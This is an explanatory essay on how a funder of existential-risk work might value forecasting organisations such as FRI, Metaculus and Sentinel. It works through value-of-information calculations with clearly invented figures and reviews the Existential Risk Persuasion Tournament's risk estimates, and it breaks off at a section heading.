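# What a forecasting organisation is worth to a funder of existential-risk work

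## The funding decision and the terms it uses

A forecasting organisation produces, collects or studies probability forecasts for other people to use. A probability forecast is an estimate of how likely a future event is, such as a 20% chance that a certain treaty lapses before 2030. Once the outcomes of many forecasts are known, anyone can compare them with the forecasts to see which forecasters are reliable. Much of the modern practice comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*, a 2025 overview by a large philanthropic funder, credits him with showing that forecasts become more accurate when researchers identify excellent forecasters, train them and pool their answers. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

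Some of the money for forecasting comes from donors who want to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. These donors mostly fund direct work, such as research on keeping AI systems safe, better protection against engineered pandemics, and advocacy for laws on either. A forecast does good only if somebody reads it and makes a better decision as a result.

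### The choice

Suppose a funder has $10 million and could spend all of it on direct work, where each dollar does about the same good. If the funder gives $1 million to a forecasting organisation instead, $9 million remains. To make up for the $1 million, the forecasts have to make the remaining $9 million do about 11% more good than it otherwise would, or improve other people's decisions by an equivalent amount.

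Those other people may matter more than the funder. One donor's budget is small compared with what governments and AI companies spend, so a forecast's slight effect on their plans could outweigh any effect it has on the donor's own grants. The effect on their plans is also much harder to observe, because a funder knows whether a forecast changed its own mind but usually has to rely on someone else's account of what happened inside a ministry.

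There is no firm figure for the value of direct work either. Coefficient Giving (2025), known as Open Philanthropy until November of that year, chooses causes by how many individuals they affect and how deeply, how little philanthropic money they already attract, and how much additional money could achieve. Within a cause, it looks for the most expected impact per dollar. But where the goal is something like a lower probability of a catastrophe from bioterrorism, it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less illuminating and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. A funder choosing between forecasting and direct work is therefore comparing two rough estimates, and it would be unfair to demand hard numbers only from the forecasters.

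A forecast also needs more than an important subject to be useful. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for projects on AI and forecasting that closed in February 2026, asked for forecasts that were "action-guiding". It gave the counterexample of an election whose result may matter enormously. Even if a candidate's chances rise from 45% to 60%, most people have no reason to do anything differently.

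### What forecasting organisations do

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock and others founded, studies how to improve forecasts and collects them from subject experts and superforecasters. Metaculus runs a public forecasting website and holds tournaments on it. Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock's research, runs forecasting studies and teaches people to forecast. Sentinel watches the news and social media for events that could escalate into a global catastrophe, and publishes its forecasters' assessments in a weekly brief.

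These bodies sell rather different things, and a donor who likes one has no particular reason to like the rest.

Research on forecasting methods studies how to put questions to forecasters, combine their answers and judge them, including on questions that nobody will be able to settle for decades. The benefit arrives late and spreads to everyone who forecasts afterwards. How much more of this research the world needs is open to doubt. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a blog post, set off a public dispute over forecasting grants in 2026. In the comments, a staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argued that further spending on precise calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur) is probably not worthwhile. He knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% and one of 65%.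 His point is fair for fine adjustments to forecasts on ordinary questions, but it has less force for extinction risks, where careful people disagree by far more than two percentage points.

Platforms combine many people's answers to the same questions, so each additional forecast costs little. Prediction markets do something similar with bets, and the price serves as the probability. FRI's chief executive, replying to the same post, said that the markets have no good way to collect forecasts of a policy's effects, reward long-range and low-probability forecasts poorly, and discourage traders from sharing their reasons. He added that ordinary platforms rarely attract the experts on whom policymakers rely. He runs an organisation that offers the alternative, so he is hardly neutral. But his complaint about incentives is sound, because a trader can find better uses for money than a bet on an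 event with a 1% chance that doesn't pay out until 2060.

Expert panels instead pay selected people to answer. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, FRI asks the same group questions about AI over time. The funder gets a record of what different kinds of specialist believed and, later, of who was right. The record is useful even when the experts do badly, but it may be of little help to a funder who needs an answer this year.

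Advice to decision-makers starts with a client who already has a decision to make. The Swift Centre, whose representative also joined the argument, earns most of its income from projects for organisations that want forecasts to inform their own decisions. Founders Pledge recently paid to start a forecasting practice inside a think tank on international security. Nearly everyone its investigator interviewed valued the work that goes into a forecast: writing down a precise question, bringing disagreements into the open and breaking the reasoning into parts. They regarded good forecasts as almost a side-effect. If they are right, a donor should judge this kind of grant primarily by how an institution's habits change, and only secondarily by how accurate the forecasts are.

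Many organisations do several of these things. FRI researches methods, runs panels and advises governments and AI companies. Sentinel resembles an adviser, but it has no client and publishes for anyone who might act. Sentinel contrasts itself with FRI on speed. It says that it works in days and weeks while academic publications take months or years, and that the authority they gain may not justify the delay when events move fast. In its funding appeal, Sentinel said it was operating on $300,000 a year with five part-time forecasters, and asked for a budget of about $1.6 million. FRI's largest grant works out at about $3.4 million a year.

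### Who has paid for it

Open Philanthropy began making forecasting grants in 2015. The money it directed came mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. For years forecasting had no separate department, and the AI governance team handled the grants. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) announced a dedicated programme with two full-time staff, including himself. He wrote that the team was still uncertain which type of project was most promising and would probably fund a variety.

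Open Philanthropy supported planning work by Tetlock in October 2021, then gave FRI two grants totalling $6,305,675 over three years for a new forecasting platform and tests of different techniques. A larger award followed in February 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists it as two grants totalling $10,080,000 over three years, and Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* gives the same total. The money was for research on the difficulties of forecasting existential risk, estimates of the risks, and the search for early warning signals. Three smaller awards, of $150,000, $75,000 and $60,000, supported particular projects or rewarded completed work.

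Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI rather than its forecasting budget. That programme provided a further $1,071,000 for an FRI panel of AI experts, bringing the FRI grants to about $17.7 million, excluding the planning work of 2021. Metaculus received about $11.9 million across the five grants that Open Philanthropy lists, including $11.25 million to develop its platform. One of the five, a $532,400 grant for a tournament, also came from the AI-risk programme.

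The totals for the whole field are less certain. An early version of Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* counted 22 grants and more than $26 million; by 2025 the total was 31 grants and more than $44 million. The post that started the 2026 dispute estimated that the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Its author said he had added up entries in the funder's spreadsheets, and he accepted a correction when the Swift Centre denied having received millions. The higher figure also includes other recipients and investments in companies, so it is better read as an order of magnitude.

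When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, it turned its programme areas into funds that other donors could join. One was the Forecasting Fund. Coefficient Giving promised $8–10 million in grants in the fund's call for proposals. On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, it added a notice that it was winding the fund down and expected to support fewer projects than announced. The fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

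Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice, and no public explanation from the funder has turned up elsewhere. Sempere (2026) covered the closure in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, a newsletter for paying subscribers. A general shortage of money looks like a poor explanation, since Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation had directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% on the year before. A commenter in the dispute put the Forecasting Fund's grants for that year at $15.9 million, which would be under 2% of the total. The funder may have come to think less of forecasting, or it may have wanted the people who use forecasts to choose which ones to buy. The notices do not help to distinguish these two reasons, which would have very different implications for another donor.

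After the move, a forecasting proposal presumably has to compete with proposals for AI safety research within a fund for AI risk, rather than with other forecasting proposals. A new Transformative AI Fund may provide another source of money. EA Funds, which pools donations, is launching it and names forecasting among the fields it will support.

### Terms

A **prior** is the probability a person assigns to an event before seeing new evidence. Two funders with different priors can respond to the same forecast in opposite ways. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, a funder whose prior was 2% has reason to worry more, while one whose prior was 40% has reason to worry less.

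**AI timelines** are a person's probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* gave roughly a 15% chance of artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about 2027, and a 50% chance by the late 2030s. Partly for that reason, he was most enthusiastic about forecasting grants closely related to AI. He also thought most of the funder's past forecasting grants were much less valuable in expectation than its AI safety grants. The stated level matters as much as the date, because someone who expects AI to handle routine office work by 2028 may still think superintelligence is decades away.

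A **moral weight** is how much a unit of benefit to one group counts relative to the same benefit to another. A family that can afford either an operation to relieve its dog's pain or a child's school trip has to weigh the dog's relief against the child's pleasure. Funders make similar comparisons on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving lists over 100,000 human lives saved and better conditions for more than 3 billion farm animals among its results. To judge which is the greater achievement, one has to decide how much a chicken's welfare counts. For existential-risk work, the group whose benefit must be weighed is mostly people who might live in the future.

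**Moral uncertainty** is uncertainty about which moral view is right, rather than about the facts. Someone may know exactly how farmers raise chickens and still not know whether it is wrong to eat them, and a forecast of chicken production will not settle that question.

**Marginal value** is the good done by the next dollar given, which can differ greatly from the average good done per dollar. The first smoke alarm in a house may save the family, but a fifth adds very little, even if the five together were an excellent purchase. A donor can therefore think the $44 million was well spent and still decline to add to it, or think most of it was wasted and still find one project worth backing. Sentinel, for instance, wanted to raise its spending on forecasters from about $85,000 a year to $264,000. A new donor would be paying for the extra $179,000 of forecasting, and should ask what that would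 add to the existing weekly brief.

### The order of the steps

The funder's first step is to calculate what a forecast is worth, because the calculation shows which facts and opinions matter. Several of the inputs are the funder's own views, so the funder then varies them one at a time, starting with which risks matter, then AI timelines, then moral weights and moral uncertainty. After that, the funder can look for questions whose answers would change a grant. It is worth finding out how accurate the forecasts are, and whether anyone acts on them, only for those questions. The last step is to compare the forecasting organisation with the best alternative grant.

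## Calculating what a forecast is worth to a funder

A forecast is worth the average improvement it makes to the outcomes of the funder's grants. This is hard to calculate before buying, when nobody knows what the forecast will be. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets out a method for businesses deciding whether to pay for a sample, and it applies to grants with little change.

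To calculate what a forecast is worth, the funder first lists the results the forecast could give. For each result, it works out what it would then believe and which grant would then look best. It averages the good it would expect from those grants, weighting each by how likely it now thinks that result is. Finally, it subtracts the good it expects from the grant it would make without the forecast.

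*Value of information = expected good of the best choice after the forecast − expected good of the best choice without it*

"Expected" means averaged over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the procedure preposterior analysis, because the funder reasons before seeing a forecast about what it will believe after seeing it. They have the decision-maker first use judgement to pick a few reasonable actions and then do the calculation for those, since they did not think anyone could do it for every conceivable action.

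### Two grants and a break-even probability

Suppose a funder is choosing between two grants. Grant A would fund work to reduce existential risk from AI, and Grant B would fund global health. The unit of value is the good that one dollar does in global health, so Grant B yields 1 per dollar whatever happens with AI. Grant A yields 3 per dollar if AI risk is high and 0.5 if it is low. These numbers are invented for illustration. The 3 includes a moral weight for future people, which we hold fixed for now.

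If the funder's probability of high risk is p, the expected yield of grant A is 3p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 2.5p. This equals grant B's expected yield of 1 when p is 0.2, the break-even probability. The funder should choose A if p is higher than that and B if it is lower. The break-even probability is well under a half because A does so much more good when risk is high, so a funder who thinks AI risk is probably low can still be right to pay for work on it.

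A funder with perfect information knows for certain whether risk is high or low. It chooses A if risk is high and gets 3, or B if risk is low and gets 1. With a prior of 0.5, that averages 2 per dollar. Without the information, the funder would choose A and expect 1.75, so perfect information is worth 0.25 per dollar.

A quicker way to reach the same number is to calculate the expected loss from choosing wrongly under uncertainty, which Ades, Lu and Claxton (2004) equate with the value of perfect information in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations in Medical Decision Modeling*. Choosing A when risk is low loses 0.5 per dollar compared with B, and choosing B when risk is high loses 2 compared with A. If the prior probability of high risk is 0.9, the funder chooses A and has a 10% chance of losing 0.5, so perfect information is worth 0.05 per dollar. At 0.05, the funder chooses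 B and has a 5% chance of losing 2, which makes perfect information worth 0.10. At 0.2, the two grants look equally good, and perfect information is worth 0.40, the expected loss from either choice.

So the information is worth most at 0.2, where the funder is torn between the grants, and not at 0.5, where it is most unsure about AI. This matters for a common argument for research on priorities. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argue that people working on existential risk are so unsure which actions help that there must be valuable information to gain, provided that researchers can get it with reasonable effort. They choose questions where different answers would imply different priorities, such as when AI might take off and whether civilisation could recover from a collapse. Their argument depends mostly on that choice, because a funder has no reason to pay for research on a question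 if no answer would change its grants.

The value of perfect information is also the most that any forecast can be worth, and sometimes it is low enough to rule out a purchase. Take again a funder with $10 million who could give $1 million of it to forecasters. At a prior of 0.9, spending everything on A yields 27.5 million units, while paying for infallible forecasts and spending the remaining $9 million perfectly yields 25.2 million, so no improvement in forecasting could make the purchase worthwhile. Infallible forecasts would be slightly better than not buying any at a prior of 0.5 (18 million units against 17.5 million) and slightly worse at 0.05 (9.9 million against 10 million).

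### Forecasts that are sometimes wrong

Real forecasters are fallible. Suppose theirs is a simple forecast of "high" or "low" that is right 70% of the time in each state.

If the funder's prior probability of high risk is 0.2, then risk is high in 20 of 100 cases, and the forecast is "high" in 14 of those. Risk is low in the other 80, but the forecast is wrongly "high" in 24. Of the 38 forecasts of high risk, 14 are therefore correct, so after seeing one the funder should raise the probability to about 0.37. Grant A then yields 1.42 per dollar, and the funder chooses it. After a forecast of low risk, the probability falls to about 0.10 and the funder chooses B. Over the 100 cases, the funder averages 1.16 per dollar, compared with 1 without the forecast, so the forecast is worth 0.16 per dollar.

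With a prior of 0.5 the same forecast is worth nothing. A forecast of high risk raises the probability to 0.7, and one of low risk cuts it to 0.3. Both are above 0.2, so the funder chooses A either way.

| Prior for high AI risk | Choice with no forecast | Good per dollar with no forecast | Perfect information adds | A 70% accurate forecast adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | 2.75 | 0.05 | 0 |
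| 0.5 | A | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Either | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | B | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove the general rule that information has positive value if and only if it has some chance of moving the decision-maker's belief outside a "confidence set". This set contains the beliefs at which every action that was optimal under the prior is still optimal. For the funder whose prior is 0.5, it runs from 0.2 to 1. A forecast of low risk would move the funder's belief below 0.2 only if its source is right more than 80% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the forecast is worth 0.125 per dollar, half as much as certainty.

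The same reasoning, applied in reverse, shows that the 70% forecast is worth having only if the prior is between about 0.10 and 0.37. Outside that range, the forecast would never change how the funder allocates its money.

Skipping this work and discounting the value of perfect information by some rough measure of quality can give a very inaccurate answer. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, gives the example of an oil company considering a well that it values at $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. If the company is neutral about risk, perfect information would be worth just under $4 million to it, but by Bickel's formula the survey is worth only about $0.8 million, less than its price.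 The company would wrongly buy the survey if it compared the price with the value of perfect information. Halving that value because the correlation is 0.5 would also overvalue the survey, at about $2 million.

The survey is worth so little because the company already leans towards drilling, and most survey results would not stop it. If drilling and not drilling had looked equally good, the survey would have been worth half as much as perfect information. Bickel proves that, in problems of this form, imperfect information is worth the largest fraction of the value of perfect information when the decision-maker is indifferent. A fallible forecast is therefore worth less to a client that has nearly made up its mind, both because perfect information is worth less to that client and because the forecast captures a smaller fraction of that value.

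### Whether information can do harm

Under this formula, the value of information is never negative, because the funder could always ignore the forecast and do as well as if it had never seen it. Choosing the best grant after each possible result does at least as well.

This holds only on average. In 24 of the 100 cases above, the forecast leads the funder to give to A when B would have been better. The funder accepts those mistakes because it gains more in the 14 cases where it rightly switches to A than it loses in the 24.

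The guarantee also depends on several assumptions about the funder and its situation that a funder of existential-risk work has reason to check. The most obvious is that the forecast is free. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of a sample from its value and call the result the net gain, which can easily be negative. They also insist on measuring value and cost in the same unit. In their example, a clinic director testing a new drug might measure both the benefits of a better decision and the cost of the experiment in patients cured. For a donor, the cost of a forecast is the good that the money would otherwise have done. At a prior of 0.2, a dollar spent on forecasters forgoes 1 unit of good, but at 0.5 it forgoes 1.75, because the dollar would otherwise go to grant A. The funder may also lose the chance to act while waiting for the forecast.

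The calculation also assumes that the funder reads the forecast correctly. Suppose the funder with a prior of 0.5 treats the 70% forecaster as always right, and switches to B at every forecast of low risk. It then averages 1.625 per dollar, compared with 1.75 if it had never heard of the forecaster. The forecasts are honest and fairly accurate, so the loss of 0.125 per dollar comes entirely from trusting them too much. Small donors who defer to well-known forecasters seem especially exposed to this.

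The proof also needs definite probabilities. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that when a decision-maker cannot attach one well-specified probability to each possibility, the value of information may be negative, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to this ambiguity. This can happen when new evidence widens the range of probabilities a cautious person takes seriously, and the person switches to a safe option that looked worse before. Many people have no single number for the chance of an AI catastrophe, so this is a real concern. The usual response is to choose a number anyway and test how much the answer changes with other numbers.

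Finally, the formula models a single decision-maker, but anyone can act on a public forecast. If the forecast is that a dangerous capability is close, a donor may use it to fund defences while a company uses it to justify moving faster. It is hard to know how often that happens, but the donor's own gain from the forecast does not include the resulting damage, which has to be subtracted separately.

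### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The zero at a prior of 0.5 is an instance of a result that the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. Their theorem gives conditions under which the first small amount of information adds nothing to the expected payoff. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the conditions: there are finitely many states of the world and finitely many signals, the signals become informative smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero, and the best action does not jump as soon as the amount rises above zero.

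The variable in the example is the forecaster's accuracy. At 50%, the forecast is no better than a coin toss and is worth nothing. For the funder with a prior of 0.5, raising accuracy from 50% to 80% also adds nothing, but each percentage point above 80% adds 0.0125 per dollar. The returns to spending on accuracy therefore rise before they fall, if they fall at all. Chade and Schlee conclude that people will not buy small quantities of information, and that as the price falls, demand jumps from nothing to a substantial amount. A forecasting project that receives half its budget may deliver much less than half its value.

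The theorem has exceptions, including the funder at break-even. With a prior of exactly 0.2, even the slightest evidence makes one choice better than the other, so every percentage point of accuracy above 50%, including the first, is worth 0.008 per dollar.

De Lara and Gossner use insurance to illustrate a case in between. Someone who has firmly decided against insuring gains nothing from slight news about the risk. Someone on the verge of buying gains in proportion to how far the news moves their belief. Someone who is already insured, and can adjust the amount of cover, gains in proportion to the square of that movement, so news that moves it half as far is worth a quarter as much. Many funders resemble this last person because they spread their money over several causes and shift the shares a little each year. A weak forecast is worth a little to them. The example gives a value of zero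 partly because it makes the funder choose all of A or all of B.

The value of a small amount of information also depends on how one defines the amount. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the information can be expected to move beliefs. If the decision-maker gets the most useful information of each quantity, the first small amount always has positive value. If they get the least useful, it is almost always worthless.

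At a prior of 0.5, a forecaster who always has a 70% chance of being right is worth nothing. One who usually has nothing to report, but has a 10% chance of discovering the true state and proving it, is worth a tenth of perfect information, or 0.025 per dollar. A small forecasting organisation whose clients have fairly settled views would probably do better to look for rare, decisive evidence than to shift everyone's probabilities by a few points. Sentinel's watch for early signs of a catastrophe is closer to looking for decisive evidence, if the signs are clear when they appear.

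### From one forecast to an organisation

The values so far are per dollar of grants. To value an organisation, the funder has to multiply that figure by the amount of money the forecasts could redirect, then reduce the result to account for forecasts that nobody uses and for what users would have known anyway.

*Value of the organisation = value per dollar × money that can move × share of decisions that use the forecast × share of the information not otherwise available*

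Take a larger funder, with $100 million a year, the same two grants and a prior of 0.2. The 70% forecast is worth 0.16 per dollar. Suppose the funder has already promised $70 million to long-running grantees, leaving $30 million that could go either way. Suppose also that it consults the forecast in half of its decisions, and that 40% of what the forecast contains is new to it. The value is then 0.16 × 30 million × 0.5 × 0.4, or 960,000 units, so an organisation that costs $1 million a year would fall just short of paying for itself. Multiplying 0.16 by the whole budget would instead give 16 million units, which would make almost any forecasting organisation look worth its cost.

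**The money that can move** is a multiplier, like the number of patients in Raiffa and Schlaifer's clinic, where the director multiplies the improvement in the cure rate by the number of people the decision will affect. It excludes money under contract, money a donor has restricted to one cause, and money that would go to the same place whatever the forecast. It also excludes money that the preferred grant could not absorb, because the calculation assumes that the last dollar moved to A does as much good as the first. If A has room for only $10 million at that rate, the movable sum is at most $10 million.

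The budgets of governments and other users can count too, but each user needs a separate calculation. The forecast that is worth 0.16 per dollar to the funder, whose prior is 0.2, is worth nothing to a ministry with the same options and a prior of 0.5. Multiplying one client's gain by the combined budgets of everyone on the mailing list would be a serious mistake.

**The share of decisions that use the forecast.** A decision-maker who reads a forecast uses it only if they are willing to act differently when the result is unwelcome. A grants committee that circulates a forecast after settling its budget has a share of zero, even if its members praise the forecast. The 50% here is only a placeholder, since estimating the actual share requires evidence about particular institutions.

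**The share of the information not otherwise available.** A funder can already read news coverage, public forecasting websites and researchers' published views at little or no cost. The organisation deserves credit only for what it adds to these. A single percentage is a crude measure of that addition, because the value of information depends, sometimes in unexpected ways, on what the funder already has.

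Suppose the funder with a prior of 0.2 can already see a free forecast that is right 70% of the time, and a forecasting organisation offers a second one that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. If both forecasts are "high", the funder chooses A, and if both are "low", it chooses B. It would have made the same choices with the free forecast alone. If the forecasts disagree, they cancel out and leave the funder at 0.2, where the grants are equally good, so it loses nothing by following the free forecast. The second forecast provides new information but is worth nothing to the funder, because it never leads to a better choice.

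At a prior of 0.5, by contrast, neither forecast is worth anything alone, but two forecasts of low risk together lower the probability to about 0.16. That is enough to switch the grant to B, and the pair is worth about 0.03 per dollar. Bickel cites a similar finding that learning about two separate uncertainties together can be worth more or less than the sum of learning about each. If the decision is large enough to justify the work, the funder should drop the percentage and run the whole calculation twice, once with the free sources alone and once with the organisation's forecast added.

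The example with two forecasts also shows why a change in belief should not be counted as a benefit in itself. At a prior of 0.5, the 70% forecast moves the funder's probability up or down by 20 percentage points, but the funder gains nothing from it. At a prior of 0.2, it moves the probability by at most 17 points, yet the funder gains 0.16 per dollar. An organisation that reports how far its work shifted people's probabilities has therefore not yet reported a benefit, and the same caution applies to FRI's own metric for how informative a question is. Shifts can accumulate, and a forecast that changes nothing today may be half of the evidence that changes a grant next year, as with the pair of forecasts at 0.5. But anyone who defends a forecast on these grounds should say what the other half of the evidence would be and which grant it would change.

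These calculations depend on the funder's prior, and Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that no one can avoid this by claiming to have no opinion. They observe that people with different priors often reach the same decision once they have the data, but that the decision whether to pay for data "must always depend critically on the prior distribution". The funder does not need an exact number, however. For the 70% forecast, it needs to know only whether its prior lies between about 0.10 and 0.37, and a funder confident that its prior is well outside that range can decline without further calculation.

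## How the funder's view of which risks matter changes the value

The running example has a single prior, the probability that AI risk is high. A funder usually needs several, because money for AI safety could also go to preventing engineered pandemics, nuclear war or a risk few people have thought of. Forecasts that compare these risks are useful only if the funder would move money from one to another.

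### Writing down the prior and the rule

For each risk, the funder needs a definition of the disaster, a date, and a probability that it happens by then. The definition can change how the risks rank. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a catastrophe, but perhaps not an existential one.

The funder also has to guess how much of each risk a grant would remove. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $10 million would cut the risk of extinction from nuclear war by one part in 1,000 and the risk of extinction from AI by only one part in 10,000. The funder's rule is then to pay for AI work if extinction from AI is more than ten times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, and for nuclear work if it is less than ten times as likely. This threshold of ten corresponds to the break-even probability of 0.2 in the running example. A funder who writes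 the rule down before seeing any forecasts will also find it harder to explain away an unwelcome forecast.

### Money that cannot move

If the funder can move only 30% of its budget, the forecast that was worth 0.16 per dollar at a prior of 0.2 is worth 0.048 per dollar of the whole budget. If the funder has committed everything to AI, a forecast that compares AI with other causes is worth nothing. Some commitments expire, though, and a forecast that is still current may influence the renewal of a three-year grant.

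A funder's strong beliefs can fix where its money goes as firmly as a contract can. Emrik (2022), in *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, argued that forecasting is largely wasted on people whose estimates already favour direct work, if no likely evidence would change their priorities. Misha Yagudin, a commenter, replied that the information was still very valuable to the FTX Future Fund, a large donor backed by a cryptocurrency exchange. If the fund had come to think AI risk was really high, it might have paid for almost nothing except work on that risk. Emrik agreed. Both points can be right, because a 70% forecast that is worthless to a funder with a prior of 0.5 is valuable to one with a prior of 0.2.

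A funder committed to one risk still has to choose between grants within it. Suppose it must spend its whole budget on AI risk and can fund either technical research, which yields 1 per dollar, or advocacy for a new law, which yields 3 if legislators are ready to act and 0.5 if they aren't. If it puts the chance that they are ready at 20%, a 70% accurate forecast of their readiness is worth 0.16 per dollar. That is more than three times what the forecast comparing causes is worth to the funder with 30% of its budget free. Emrik suspected that the choice between research strategies depends mostly on their technical plausibility and much less on when AI arrives. This is a reasonable doubt about the value of forecasting dates, but it has little bearing on forecasts of whether a law will pass.

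### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The main attempt to supply probabilities for several risks at once is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director compared the project to the long-running surveys of economists' inflation expectations. He said that people who debate policy on existential risk rarely state the probability they start from, which makes it hard to discuss where they disagree.

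The 169 participants were superforecasters and subject experts in roughly equal numbers. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed a commitment of at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and payment of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants made forecasts alone in the first of four stages, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers.

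Accurate forecasts of extinction are hard to reward, because nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting it. Feedback on accuracy is also very slow, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that this makes ordinary tournaments a bad fit for the subject. For dates after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the answers of the other superforecasters and experts, and scored higher the closer they came. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

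A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet this definition of a catastrophe. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades.

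Hadshar, in a summary written with FRI, compared the superforecasters' medians with the estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord's estimates should be somewhat higher, because they run to 2120 and include disasters that humanity survives but that destroy its potential.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) |
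|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.67% |

The experts were more worried, with the median AI expert giving a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median expert forecasts of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction from all causes combined. A commenter on the announcement added that the nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%.

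Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published version of the results, that months of argument barely narrowed these gaps. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when feedback is unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

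Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, offered a simpler explanation, which Astral Codex Ten quotes. The organisers spread participants' efforts to persuade each other over 59 questions and assigned each person at least 15. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements about AI. Many experts also dropped out. A commenter on FRI's announcement gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

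More time and a narrower subject do not seem to be enough to produce agreement. FRI later brought together 22 people to discuss AI alone. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. According to FRI's research director, they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours and came to understand each other's arguments, but converged very little. A funder will probably wait a long time for the two camps to agree.

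### Choosing among the estimates

The funder therefore has to decide whose numbers to use. It cannot just follow the more accurate forecasters, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Forecasters with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predict other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though that fifth was only five experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting one another, which may only mean that they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

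Some of these disagreements would not change a grant. The superforecasters and the experts differ about eightfold on the probability of extinction from AI, but both groups' medians make it about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. The rule above switches funding from nuclear work to AI at a ratio of ten, so the funder would pay for nuclear work whichever group it believed. With Ord's numbers the ratio is 100, and the money would go to AI. Hadshar describes Ord and the superforecasters as agreeing on the ratios between risks, but their ratios of AI risk to nuclear risk differ by a factor of about 20.

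The funder in the running example is choosing between AI and global health, so the absolute level of AI risk matters to it and the eightfold gap could well decide the grant. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear and biological risks, so the ratios between the estimates are likely to be more stable than their levels.

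The tournament is less help to a funder choosing between nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, while by Ord's estimates an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic is 33 times as likely as one from nuclear war. But FRI left the question about engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because some of its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Most participants answered it only once, in a survey afterwards, so their estimates did not benefit from months of discussion.

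The participants did not allocate money by probability alone. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. But when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, they gave AI the largest share, as did the experts. FRI also asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded relative to the other risks. If so, a funder who uses their probabilities but not their view of existing spending could reach the opposite decision from theirs.

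All these forecasts also predate the release of ChatGPT. When FRI followed up with a few participants in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers, but a funder using the forecasts now still has to allow for several more years of AI progress.

### A funder that published its thresholds

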